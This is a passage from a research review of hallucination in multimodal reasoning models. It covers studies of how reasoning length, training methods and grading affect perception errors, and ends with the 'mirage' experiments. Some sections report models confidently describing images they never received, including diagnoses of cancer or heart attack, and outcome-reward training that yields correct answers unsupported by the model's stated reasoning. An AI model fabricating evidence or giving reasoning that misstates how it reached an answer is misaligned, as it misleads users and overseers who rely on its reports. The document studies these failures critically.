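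Liu and colleagues report no RH-AUC for base models, so the metric is also of little use for comparing them with reasoning models. When they plotted reasoning accuracy against perception accuracy, they found that base models typically reasoned worse and hallucinated less than the reasoning models built on them.

Among the reasoning models, the larger ones generally had a higher RH-AUC and deteriorated less at long reasoning lengths. Models trained with reinforcement learning alone did better on average than models that were fine-tuned first. Liu and colleagues also concluded that the kind of training data matters more than the amount. Ocean-R1, which was trained first for reasoning and then for perception, had the highest score. MM-R1 did well with 6,000 mathematical examples, whereas LLM-R1, with more than 60,000 perception samples, tied with R1-OneVision for the lowest score. The nine models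 differ in size, data and training route at once, so these findings are hypotheses to test by retraining. The finding about model size is also harder to interpret because RH-AUC partly measures the small models' instability across reasoning lengths.

### Stopping the reasoning partway

In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) found a similar rise and fall. They let a model reason normally, cut it off at a comma, a full stop or a line break, and prompted it to answer at once, which they call an early decision. They repeated this at different points to measure how accuracy changes from no reasoning (a direct answer) to the full chain. This method avoids the problems with steering because the model writes the text before the cut as it normally would, without changes to its hidden states.

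They applied it to R1-OneVision, Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker, which Chen, Tu and colleagues trained in their study of fine-tuning. Of the four benchmarks, MathVerse and LogicVista mainly test reasoning, while MMStar and HallusionBench depend more on reading the image. Accuracy rose early in the reasoning chain on all four, then levelled off and in some cases declined. On MMStar and HallusionBench it ended more than 2 points below its peak, a drop that Tian and colleagues say almost cancels the benefit of reasoning.

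Even on these two benchmarks, the models were slightly more accurate after their full reasoning than when they answered directly. The loss is relative to the best stopping point, which the researchers could identify only after seeing the results. The score at that point is likely to be a little too high by luck, because it is the highest of several noisy measurements. On a benchmark the size of HallusionBench, a single score near 50% has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, though the error in the difference between two stopping points should be smaller because the questions are the same.

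Tian and colleagues then looked at the questions that Vision-R1 got wrong after full reasoning. They had GPT-5 sort the errors into three categories:

- Perception errors, such as misread charts or hallucinated details, made up 55% of the total.
- Logical errors, including bad arithmetic, made up 33%.
- The remaining 12% or so were errors of knowledge.

In the paper, an error is recoverable if the model gave the right answer at any earlier stopping point. Recoverable perception errors made up about 32%, apparently of all errors, since the paper also describes them as the majority of perception errors. If so, nearly six in ten perception errors were recoverable. Recoverable errors were more common on MMStar and HallusionBench than on the two reasoning benchmarks.

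This is the most direct evidence so far that the reasoning chain itself can lead a model away from what the image shows. But the criterion is lenient, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge, because the model gets many attempts. A model that guessed independently among four options at five stopping points would be right at least once 76% of the time. Chance explains less than this in practice, because a model's answers at consecutive stopping points in the same chain are usually the same. Still, some of the "recovered" answers must be lucky guesses. A stricter test would pick one stopping point in advance and count how many answers change from right to wrong after it, and how many from wrong to right.

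### Mixed results against the base model

Tian and colleagues also list scores for the base model and the three reasoning models on four general benchmarks. These don't support the claim that reasoning models consistently do worse than the models they came from:

| Model | MMMU | MMStar | HallusionBench | MM-Vet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 52.7 | 54.9 | 50.0 | 64.8 | 55.6 |
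| R1-OneVision | 54.3 | 54.1 | 52.5 | 65.2 | 56.5 |
| VLAA-Thinker | 59.1 | 49.7 | 54.7 | 70.0 | 58.4 |
| Vision-R1 | 57.6 | 61.4 | 49.5 | 71.1 | 59.9 |

All three reasoning models have a higher average score than the base model. On MMStar and HallusionBench, where hallucination should do the most harm, the reasoning models score higher than the base model in three of the six comparisons and lower in the other three. VLAA-Thinker gained 4.7 points on HallusionBench but lost 5.2 on MMStar. The gains were larger and more uniform on six mathematics and logic benchmarks, where the base model averaged 40.1 and the reasoning models averaged between 46.1 and 49.1.

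R1-OneVision and Vision-R1 were among the models that Liu and colleagues found to be worse than the base, so the two studies disagree about the same models. The benchmarks may explain part of the disagreement. MMMU and MM-Vet reward knowledge and inference as well as accurate reading, so a model that reasons better can gain more on them than it loses through misreadings. Better reasoning helps little with a question such as whether there is a ball in the picture.

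Tian and colleagues took most of their comparison scores from the papers that introduced the models, and the rest from a public leaderboard or their own runs. The source of a score also matters because developers tend to test their own models with prompts that suit them, and small differences in set-up can change a score by more than the gaps between the models being compared. For R1-OneVision on MMStar, Tian and colleagues report 54.1, while *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (Ma, Suo and colleagues, 2026) reports 52.8. That difference of 1.3 points is larger than the 0.8 by which R1-OneVision trails the base model in the table.

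Liu and colleagues ran their own tests, so their comparison is the better controlled of the two. It supports the conclusion that these reasoning models are worse at simple questions about what an image shows, but not that they are worse at tasks with images in general.

### Length or kind of reasoning

Both studies attribute the decline to a loss of attention to the image as the chain of thought grows. Ma and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because attention to the image also fades in models that don't reason. They looked for a cause specific to chains of thought and found that hallucinations were unevenly spread along the chain.

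They worked mainly with R1-OneVision and asked it to describe images in detail. GPT-5 divided each chain into segments and labelled each one as normal or "divergent", meaning that the model was making associations instead of describing or deducing. Three annotators with graduate training checked the labels. The rate of hallucination was about five times higher in divergent segments. The baseball example fits this account well. R1-OneVision didn't need a long chain to go wrong, because the error came in its first few sentences, when it moved from what the picture shows to what a baseball game involves.

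However, annotators are more likely to label a sentence associative if it speculates about what is in the picture, and such sentences are also more likely to be false. The fivefold difference may therefore reflect little more than guesses being wrong more often than observations.

Ma and colleagues added an experiment that avoids part of this problem. While PixelReasoner, another reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, was generating its answer, they lowered the probability of words for which the image tokens gave an uncertain signal. When they did this only in divergent steps, CHAIR, a standard measure of invented objects (lower is better), fell from 22.0 to 15.4, and accuracy on MathVista rose from 62.6% to 64.0%. Doing it only in normal steps changed almost nothing. Doing it in all steps reduced CHAIR about as much, to 16.1, but lowered MathVista accuracy to 61.4%. The method identified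 divergent steps by the same uncertainty score that it then penalized, so normal steps had less to correct, and part of the contrast results from the experiment's design.

If Ma and colleagues are right, models hallucinate more in longer reasoning chains because those chains contain more associative steps, not because they contain more tokens. A long chain of careful description might then do no harm. The length experiments can't rule this out, since a model steered towards longer reasoning may also speculate more. Ma and colleagues did not test base models, so their results don't show whether reasoning training makes a model more inclined to speculate or only gives it more chances to by lengthening its reasoning.

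### Other model families

Liu and colleagues name their reliance on Qwen2.5-VL as the other main limit of their study. Tian and colleagues don't address this limit, because they tested three models from the same family, two of which Liu and colleagues also used. The agreement between the studies therefore confirms the method more than it shows that the finding holds for other model families.

In *When to Think and When to Look*, Bi, Bellos and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of thinking across ten variants of the newer models InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, with generous token limits and several attempts per question. They concluded that more thinking is not always better, which agrees with the rise and fall in the older models. But their benchmark, MMMU, requires a good deal of knowledge across many academic subjects, so a wrong answer is weak evidence of a misread image.

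Ling, Zhang and colleagues' pictures of reversed roles, such as the rabbit chasing a tiger, are closer to a test of perception, and Qwen3-VL-8B did much better on them when it reasoned first. A quick answer based on expectation is likely to be wrong for these pictures, but a model that first writes down what it sees may notice the reversal. Reasoning doesn't help in the same way when the question is whether a cup is visible at a juice stall, because the direct answer is already right and further reasoning mostly adds chances for the model to change it. Whether reasoning helps or hurts may therefore depend as much on the question as on the model, and a benchmark's mix of questions could determine which result a study reports.

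## Studies that read the reasoning step by step

A benchmark that grades only final answers can show that a model has got worse, but not which step of its reasoning went wrong. Several groups have therefore examined the chains of thought. Some read them by hand, some had language models grade them, and others used a program to compare the objects a chain mentions with a list of what the picture contains.

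### Wrong answers sorted by hand

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO, without fine-tuning it first. They then took 200 of its wrong answers from four benchmarks, mostly of mathematics and logic, and sorted them by hand into four categories:

- In a perception error, the model misread the picture, for example by attaching the label *x* to the wrong side of a figure.
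- In a reasoning error, it applied the wrong rule or theorem.
- In a calculation error, it got the arithmetic wrong.
- In an inconsistency error, its final answer differed from its own intermediate steps.

Perception errors made up 67% of the total. In many cases the logic or algebra was sound, but the model had misjudged a spatial relationship or a label. With 200 cases, sampling error alone means the true share could be between about 60% and 74%. Tian and colleagues found a share of 55% for Vision-R1, with GPT-5 as the judge. The two studies used different models, judges and benchmarks, so their shared finding that perception errors are the most common type is more reliable than either percentage.

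The 67% applies only to wrong answers. The trained model averaged about 45% correct on the four benchmarks, so if the 200 cases are typical, roughly 37% of all its answers were wrong because of misreadings. The 37% excludes misreadings that happened to end in a right answer, like answer 2 in the triangle example, because this analysis couldn't find them.

Wang and colleagues blame GRPO for giving the model no incentive to base its responses on the image, and they designed a training method that adds one. But the classification doesn't show that GRPO made perception worse, because it covers only the trained model. If a base model makes 60 perception errors and 60 other errors, and training removes half of the other errors, the share of perception errors rises from 50% to 67%, even though the model makes as many perception errors as before.

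In describing their analysis, Wang and colleagues don't say how many people judged each answer or how often the judges agreed. Agreement matters because one reasoning chain can contain several mistakes, and a judge has to decide which to count. For example, a model that misreads a label may then choose a theorem that doesn't fit the figure.

### Errors that remain after a correct description

Dong and colleagues instead tried to exclude perception errors from their benchmark, *MIRAGE*, by keeping only questions whose images models had described accurately.

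The filter has three weaknesses. DeepSeek-V3, which checked the descriptions, takes only text, so it couldn't compare them with the images. An accurate description can also leave out a detail that the question depends on. Models other than the three used for filtering may misread images that those three described well.

Each question comes with a reference chain of reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the first drafts, of which 44% were correct. DeepSeek-R1 then revised them using the correct answers, which raised the share of correct chains to 74%. A human expert and the model Grok 3 then each checked every chain, and the expert settled any disagreement. The human work took 36 hours, or just over 90 seconds per question.

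To grade a model's chain, DeepSeek-V3 extracts up to ten steps and ten claims from it and matches them with those in the reference. Precision, *P*, is the share of the model's steps that appear in the reference. Recall, *R*, is the share of the reference steps that appear in the model's chain. The step score combines the two:

*F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A model that leaves out steps loses recall even if everything it writes is true. OpenAI's o1 had the highest accuracy of the models tested, 49.7%, but a step score of 41.3. Gemini 2 Flash Thinking, at 47.6% accuracy, had a step score of 51.5. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to o1's shorter, more summarised reasoning chains.

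A language model also compares the extracted steps and claims with the reference to detect five types of hallucination, and one chain can contain several:

- Logical hallucination is faulty inference, even from correct facts.
- Factuality hallucination is a false claim about scientific principles or established knowledge.
- Spatial hallucination is an error about shapes, spatial relationships or visual operations such as rotation.
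- Context hallucination is an inconsistency between the intermediate steps and the final answer.
- Fabrication is a value, object or relationship that the model made up entirely.

Fabrication is the closest of these to invented evidence, and context hallucination corresponds to an answer that contradicts the model's own reasoning. Logical hallucination mostly falls outside this report's definition of reasoning hallucination.

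Dong and colleagues used the benchmark to test their own reasoning models, called Logos. They trained these from Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO on about 14,000 mathematics questions, moving to harder ones in a second stage. At test time, a separate language model gave Logos hints about each question. The rates of each type were:

| Type of hallucination | Qwen2.5-VL-3B → Logos-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B → Logos-7B |
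|---|---|---|
| Logical | 78.9% → 57.1% | 64.7% → 49.3% |
| Factuality | 60.1% → 47.4% | 45.7% → 39.7% |
| Spatial | 36.7% → 36.7% | 33.4% → 29.9% |
| Context | 37.9% → 31.8% | 29.3% → 23.8% |
| Fabrication | 38.1% → 24.0% | 25.5% → 15.6% |

Logical errors are the most common, whereas perception errors dominated in the sample that Wang and colleagues sorted. The two results don't conflict, because the selection of questions should produce this difference.

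Although the reward covered only the answer and its format, the trained models fabricated considerably less often than their base models. This counts against the idea that an outcome reward always increases hallucination. Spatial errors barely changed with training. They also fell less with model size. From the 3-billion to the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, fabrication fell by more than half and spatial errors by only a fifth.

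Some of the improvement may come from the hints, which added 0.2 points of accuracy to the untrained 7-billion-parameter model but 1.4 points to the trained one. GRPO alone raised accuracy from 28.8% to 33.7%, though Dong and colleagues don't break that result down by type of error. The paper also gives three different rates of logical hallucination for the same Qwen2.5-VL-7B (57.1%, 64.7% and 68.9%), a spread of 11.8 points compared with the 15-point improvement.

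Other reasoning models did not improve in the same way. R1-OneVision, which was fine-tuned before reinforcement learning, scored 22.9% on *MIRAGE*, about 6 points below its base model.

### From the chain to the answer

Fang and colleagues asked whether a hallucination in the chain carries over to the answer, and whether a clean chain guarantees a clean answer. They had reasoning models describe photographs and scored the chain and the answer separately with CHAIR, which compares the objects a text mentions with those that people have labelled in the photograph. CHAIR has two versions:

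*C*_I = invented objects / all objects mentioned

*C*_S = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

They tested MM-Eureka and R1-OneVision. When the chain contained an invented object, the answer usually did too, more often than with the base model. Answers that followed a chain with no invented objects almost always had none either. Kong and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, found the same pattern in a later experiment.

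Fang and colleagues call this a causal analysis, but they observed chains and answers without changing either. A dark or cluttered photograph could cause mistakes in both. Differences in difficulty also make the comparison with the base model uneven, since the photographs that produced hallucinated chains were probably harder than average, while the base model's rate includes easy ones too.

The task also makes a close link between the chain and the answer likely, because a model describing a picture may do little more than restate its chain in its answer. An object missing from one will usually be missing from the other. The two can differ more in a mathematics problem. CHAIR counts only objects, so a chain with no errors by that measure can still contain wrong colours, counts or positions.

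### Training on corrected chains

Fang and colleagues turned this result into a two-stage training method, C3PO. The first stage shortens the model's reasoning chains. The model answers about 20,000 questions, and a separate program removes the 10% of tokens in each chain that it rates as least informative, mostly words such as "that" and "the". The model then trains on the shortened chains, paired with its original answers. Fang and colleagues had found that reasoning models give less attention to the image than their base model does, and they wanted to remove text that competes with the image for attention.

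The second stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Qwen3-VL produces the preferred chain by correcting the model's chain with as few changes as possible, using the image, the question and a reference answer. Each question has three rejected chains: the model's own uncorrected output, one it writes with 30% of the image masked, and one it writes when instructed to make up plausible details.

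For a preferred chain *z*⁺ and a rejected chain *z*⁻, the training minimizes

−log σ( β [ log( *p*(*z*⁺) / *p*_ref(*z*⁺) ) − log( *p*(*z*⁻) / *p*_ref(*z*⁻) ) ] )

Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to the chain given the image and question, and *p*_ref is the same probability under a copy of the model frozen before this stage. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the corrected chain relative to the rejected one. A second term does the same for the chain and answer together, and a third discourages the model from lowering the probability of the preferred response.

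Fang and colleagues applied this to five reasoning models with 7 billion parameters. The sentence-level ratio in the table is the share of sentences in a description that GPT-4o mini judged to contradict human annotations. AMBER is a set of over 15,000 yes-or-no questions about objects, attributes and relations.

| Model | *C*_S before and after (lower is better) | Sentence-level ratio before and after (lower is better) | AMBER accuracy before and after |
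|---|---|---|---|
| R1-OneVision | 36.7% → 35.0% | 40.7% → 37.9% | 81.5% → 81.9% |
| Orsta-R1 | 40.7% → 35.3% | 30.6% → 26.3% | 82.9% → 84.6% |
| MM-Eureka | 44.0% → 40.0% | 30.6% → 28.1% | 83.3% → 85.0% |
| MM-R1 | 37.0% → 35.0% | 29.8% → 27.9% | 84.4% → 85.6% |
| ThinkLite-VL | 41.7% → 38.0% | 32.1% → 28.5% | 82.3% → 84.0% |

Every model improved slightly on every measure. The CHAIR test used 300 photographs, so the gains in *C*_S amount to 5 to 16 captions. AMBER is large enough that gains of more than a point are unlikely to be sampling noise, although R1-OneVision's 0.4 points could be. A model can lower its CHAIR score by mentioning fewer objects, but Fang and colleagues report that descriptions became longer in the test graded by GPT-4o mini, so brevity probably doesn't explain the result.

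It is less clear that better chains caused the improvement. On Orsta-R1, leaving out the training term that covers only the chain raised *C*_S from 35.3% to 37.3%, a difference of six captions. Leaving out the term for the whole response raised it to 39.7%. Used alone, the shortening stage lowered *C*_S by 0.4 to 3.3 points in four models and raised it by 3.3 points in R1-OneVision.

Kong and colleagues examined this kind of preference training more closely by comparing an existing method that trains on complete responses with a variant in which the preferred and rejected responses shared the same chain and differed only in the answer. The two had similar CHAIR scores, which suggests that the existing method taught the model mainly to prefer better answers. Invented objects also remained more common in the chains than in the answers.

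Their alternative adds a term that holds the preferred answer fixed and compares its probability after a sound chain with its probability after a damaged one. They damage a chain by deleting the 20% of its tokens that attended most to the image. With this method, *C*_S fell from 36.7% to 21.7% for R1-OneVision and from 34.0% to 21.3% for MM-Eureka, much larger drops than C3PO's. But Fang and colleagues had measured 44.0% for the unmodified MM-Eureka. That 10-point difference is larger than any improvement C3PO produced, so scores from the two papers aren't comparable.

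### Pointing to the wrong place

*Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) notes that a reasoning chain written only in words is hard to verify because it seldom specifies where in the image its evidence is. Some models therefore mark points or draw boxes on the image as they reason. A box is easier to check than a sentence, because a program can compare it with a box that a person drew around the right object.

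The usual measure is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and the model's is 50 pixels too far to the right, they share 5,000 of the 15,000 square pixels they cover, and the score is 0.33.

*DeFacto* (2025) distinguishes three ways these models fail. In a "mislocalized failure", both the region and the answer are wrong. In "spurious correctness", the model cites the wrong region but still answers correctly. In "faithful incorrectness", it finds the right region but answers incorrectly. Spurious correctness is the visual counterpart of answer 2 in the triangle example, and an outcome reward would reinforce it in the same way. The examples in *DeFacto* show that each failure occurs but don't establish how often.

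Even a correct box doesn't show that the model used what was inside it. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) studied reasoning chains that include pieces of the image as well as text and found that models largely ignored the visual evidence they had retrieved. A model can crop the right part of a chart, add it to the context and then answer from prior expectations instead of the crop. Comparing boxes wouldn't detect this, so a researcher would have to swap the crop for a different one and see whether the answer changed.

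### Answers that disagree with the reasoning

An outcome reward scores only the final answer, so GRPO also reinforces reasoning that concludes B when the model then correctly answers A. Over many training steps, answers could in principle become more accurate while the reasoning becomes less consistent with them.

*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) reports that plain GRPO raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions but reduced the agreement between the reasoning chain and the answer. The paper measures how often the two agree and how consistent the model is when the options are reordered. The second measure helps because a model that has worked out the answer should choose it wherever it appears in the list.

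*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) tracked a model during training with an outcome reward. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 51% to 54%. A stricter score, meant to also reflect whether the reasoning was reliable, peaked at about 51.2% after 20 to 30 steps and fell to 47.4% by step 140. If the stricter score counts only right answers with reasoning that supports them, about one in eight right answers lacked such support by the end. Adding a reward from a model that scores intermediate steps barely helped, and the stricter score again levelled off and then declined.

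The rate of mismatches varies considerably between reasoning models. Dong and colleagues found context hallucination in 47.5% of responses from QvQ-72B-Preview, a reasoning model from Qwen, and in 32.3% of those from Virgo-72B, which another team built from the same base model. Both figures come from a language model's judgments. Wang and colleagues put such inconsistencies in a separate category, but they sampled only wrong answers, so their results don't show how common the inconsistencies are when the answer is right.

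*GRPO-CARE* (2025) also describes GRPO-trained models that often reach the correct answer through incoherent reasoning. In one example, the model detected running water but didn't infer that the next step after cleaning was to turn off the tap. However, the paper concludes that GRPO improved the model's perception more than its reasoning. This is compatible with the 67% share of perception errors, since a model can get better at reading images and still make most of its mistakes in perception.

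According to *GRPO-CARE*, the trained model also attended to important objects that its chain didn't mention. Its answers may therefore have depended on visual information missing from the text. If so, an incoherent chain would be a poor record of how the model reached its answer, and the answer could still be well grounded in the image.

### Whether the written chain produced the answer

In all of these studies, a model may have written its chain to justify an answer it reached in some other way. Both misreadings and accurate descriptions in the chain might therefore have had no effect on the answer. Detailed visual language also does not prove that a model used an image. The 2026 *MIRAGE* shows this with "mirages", which models produce without an image.

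Dong and colleagues took about 10% of the questions that GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B commonly got wrong, corrected the reasoning by hand and asked the models to reconsider. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 12.1% to 68.5%, and Qwen's from 10.4% to 72.4%. The text of a chain can therefore strongly affect the answer. But a corrected chain may nearly state the answer, so a model could succeed by copying its last line. Even with correct reasoning in the context, the models still got about three in ten answers wrong.

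A stricter test would change only one visual detail in a model's own reasoning chain, such as a count of four to three. If the answer changed to match, the model was relying on that detail as written. If the answer stayed the same, the model probably took the count from the image or guessed the answer.

Researchers also disagree about how strongly correct answers are associated with good reasoning chains. Dong and colleagues report correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 between accuracy and their chain scores, while Uppaal and colleagues found only a weak correspondence between correct answers and chains that are faithful to the image. Dong and colleagues compare whole models, and a stronger model tends to do better at everything, so their correlations are weak evidence that a particular right answer has sound reasoning behind it. Their scores also reward agreement with a worked solution, which favors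 chains that reach the right result. The weak correspondence is therefore more relevant for judging a single response.

### How far to trust the graders

The best-documented check on a grader in these studies is for the overall hallucination score in Dong and colleagues' benchmark. Three language models rate each chain on five qualities, such as factual accuracy and logical consistency, by comparing it with three versions of the reference chain, and the score is the average of their ratings. Three human experts evaluated 100 responses from two models, and their judgements differed from the score by 7.5% on average. This is reassuring about the overall score, but it doesn't validate the classification of hallucinations into five types, which requires a grader to decide, for example, whether a wrong number is a fabrication or a logical error.

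All three of those graders receive only text, so they can check a detail against the reference but not against the picture. They may therefore mark a true observation as invented if the reference omits it. CHAIR and the GPT-4o mini test have a similar weakness because they depend on human annotations, which rarely list everything in a photograph.

A grader that takes images can check the reasoning against the image, but it can also misread the image. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen3-VL failed to correct some of the chains in their training data. A grader may also have the same language priors as the model it judges. If both associate juice stalls with cups, the grader is likely to approve an invented cup, and a second grader with similar training may well approve it too.

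The hallucination label is sometimes debatable. One of Fang and colleagues' examples asks whether there is a cloud in a picture of a train under an overcast sky. The original model reasoned that an overcast sky means cloud cover and answered yes, and they present this answer as a hallucination. After training with C3PO, the model wrote that it could not confirm a cloud, though many people would agree with the first answer.

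Even a fairly accurate grader can distort a rate. Let *r* be the true share of steps that misread the image, *s* the share of those that the grader catches, and *f* the share of correct steps that it flags by mistake. The share it reports is

*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*

Suppose 10% of steps are misreadings, and the grader catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the correct steps. It then flags 18% of all steps, and half of those are correct. If better training halves the true rate to 5%, the reported rate falls only to 14%, which understates the improvement. Researchers can correct for this by having people check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged steps to estimate *s* and *f*. They would need a separate sample for each type of error and each model, since a grader that spots invented objects well may be poor at checking angles in a diagram.

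## Tests in which the image is missing

To check a chain of thought against an image, a grader must be able to read the image. Researchers can avoid this requirement by removing the image. If a model is asked about a chest X-ray but doesn't receive one, it has made up every visual detail in its reply, and a grader can tell this from the text alone. These tests show whether a model detects that the image is missing and how many questions in a visual benchmark it can answer from the wording.

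### Questions about absent images

Mohammad Asadi, Jack O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford University ran both kinds of test for their 2026 paper *MIRAGE*. They call a reply a "mirage" if it describes, without any sign of doubt, visual input the model never received. To measure how often this happens, they wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, including radiology, birds, circuit diagrams and handwriting. Each question, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", presupposes an image but comes without one. Some questions, such as one about the phase of the moon, would also make sense without a picture, so the researchers added "Answer based on the image."

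The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they confidently described visual details of the missing images more than 60% of the time. GPT-5 wrote a formal radiology report on a missing chest X-ray and found nothing acutely wrong. When asked which tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with textbook detail. Gemini 3 Pro reported exactly 98 people in a missing crowd photograph.

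The rate depends heavily on the prompt. Asadi and colleagues repeated the test with a common type of evaluation instruction, to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data". Most models then produced mirages 90–100% of the time. Developers use such instructions to keep a model's answers consistent with the image, but here the instruction also implied that there was an image. The same models detected the missing image more often in their consumer chat interfaces than through the interfaces for programmers. That advantage disappeared when the prompt stated that there was one attachment, though the user's false statement makes the error more understandable in that case.

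GPT-5 judged the replies. Its instructions asked whether a reply mentioned a missing image or showed uncertainty, and the mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither:

mirage rate = 100% − share of replies that admit the image is missing or express doubt

This is broader than the definition, which requires the reply to describe something visual. A general answer about common fractures that made no claim about a picture would count as a mirage, and so would an empty reply. But a reply that invented an entire X-ray and expressed doubt about one shadow on it would not count. The published examples clearly show the behavior, but the exact rates depend on how many replies were borderline. Rates for single categories are even less precise because each category has only ten questions.

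Asadi and colleagues observe that a newer version of a model can have a higher mirage rate than an older one, and suggest that continued training may be responsible. However, they did not test any model before and after reinforcement learning, and successive versions differ in many other ways. Scoring the same model on blank images before and after GRPO tests the effect of reinforcement learning more directly.

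### Whether a mirage is a kind of hallucination

Asadi and colleagues argue that mirages are different from hallucinations. They say a model that hallucinates adds unsupported details within a valid "epistemic frame", meaning that it was given an image but gets part of it wrong. In a mirage, the frame itself is false, because the model treats an image that nobody sent as if it were there and bases the rest of the conversation on it.

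The distinction between a mirage and a hallucination is not always clear. Suppose a user asks which bone is broken in an X-ray, and the model replies that it is the left wrist. The reply is a mirage if the user attached nothing, and a hallucination if the user attached an X-ray too dark to read. If the user attached a plain white rectangle, either term could apply, since the user did send an image but there was nothing in it. The model's reply could be identical in all three cases, so the distinction depends more on what the user sent than on what the model did. It doesn't establish that the two failures have different causes inside the model.

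The false frame also comes partly from the user. A request to "interpret this chest X-ray" implies that there is an X-ray, so the model is accepting a false assumption more than inventing one.

Asadi and colleagues also point out that a mirage can come with a correct answer, but so can other invented evidence. Under the broader definition of reasoning hallucination, a mirage is an extreme case of invented evidence, in which the model makes up the whole image instead of one object in it.

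The distinction does help in choosing a remedy. Looking again can correct a miscount, but if the photograph is missing, the model should request it. Ordinary software could also detect a missing image by checking for an attachment before the question reaches the model, but it would miss a blank scan or a photograph of the wrong thing. Asadi and colleagues propose a check that covers these cases too. A controlling program compares a model's answers with and without the image and flags those that don't change. They report that this reduced the mirage rate of a system for reading heart images to zero without making its diagnoses less accurate.

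### Diagnoses from nothing

In ordinary use, a photograph that fails to upload could lead to a mirage, and the consequences would be most serious in medicine. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and give a final diagnosis for five kinds of medical image: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They sent each request 200 times with different random seeds and no image. "Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases taken together were considerably more common. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

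The researchers call this a bias towards disease, but it isn't obvious what an unbiased set of answers would be. People seldom ask about a mole that doesn't worry them, and doctors usually order a pathology slide because they suspect something. Textbooks and journals also print far more pictures of disease than of healthy tissue. Gemini may have reproduced the frequencies in its training data. Even so, the pattern could do harm, since Gemini could tell a patient whose photograph failed to upload that it showed melanoma.

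The experiment can't show how often that would happen, because each request stated that it had one attachment. It shows what Gemini 3 Pro tends to describe when told that an image is attached. The pattern may not hold for other models, and GPT-5 reported normal findings for the missing chest X-ray in Phantom-0.

### Benchmark scores without the images

If a model can answer a visual benchmark without the pictures, its score is a poor measure of how well it sees. Asadi and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, with and without the images or video frames. The prompts were the same in both conditions and did not mention that anything was missing. They define the mirage score as

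mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks towards the top.

The score makes no allowance for chance. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 70% with the images and flipped a coin without them would get a mirage score of 71%, although it had learned nothing from the text. A fairer measure subtracts the chance level *c* from both accuracies:

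(accuracy without images − *c*) / (accuracy with images − *c*)

The paper gives enough detail to calculate both measures for three of the models and three of the benchmarks. MMMU-Pro covers academic subjects, MedXpertQA-MM covers medicine and MicroVQA covers microscopy. According to the paper, MMMU-Pro questions have four options and questions in the other two have five, so random guessing would average 25% on MMMU-Pro and 20% on the others.

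| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Share kept after allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
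| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

After the correction, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro keep roughly half of their accuracy, and Gemini 3 Pro keeps between a quarter and about a third. That is much less than 70–80%, but it still means that the models can infer many answers from the wording of the questions. The MMMU-Pro result is especially strong evidence of this, because the benchmark had already been filtered to remove questions that text-only models could solve.

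Gemini 3 Pro's mirage scores on MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA are just below 50%, which also conflicts with a claim in the paper. Asadi and colleagues state that accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy that images added for every model and benchmark, which would put every mirage score above 50%. The figures without images come from counts published for a later step in the study, so they may reflect a separate run.

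Some of the accuracy without images may come from memory. The prompts named the benchmark, which raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on both benchmarks where the researchers tested the effect. They suggest that models learn a benchmark's patterns from public data, and that some test questions may have leaked into that data. A model can give a remembered answer without the image, even if someone new to the benchmark couldn't guess it from the question.

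### A text-only model that beat radiologists

To test how well a model could do using only patterns in the text, Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA. This benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, and the model was trained without the X-rays. On a held-out test set, it outperformed every frontier model in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations read much like those in the benchmark's answer key, and some were indistinguishable from them.

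The model came out before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions in its original training. It must have learned regularities in how the questions and options were written. The experiment doesn't identify these regularities, but the correct option might tend to be longer, or certain findings might usually be correct when they appear together.

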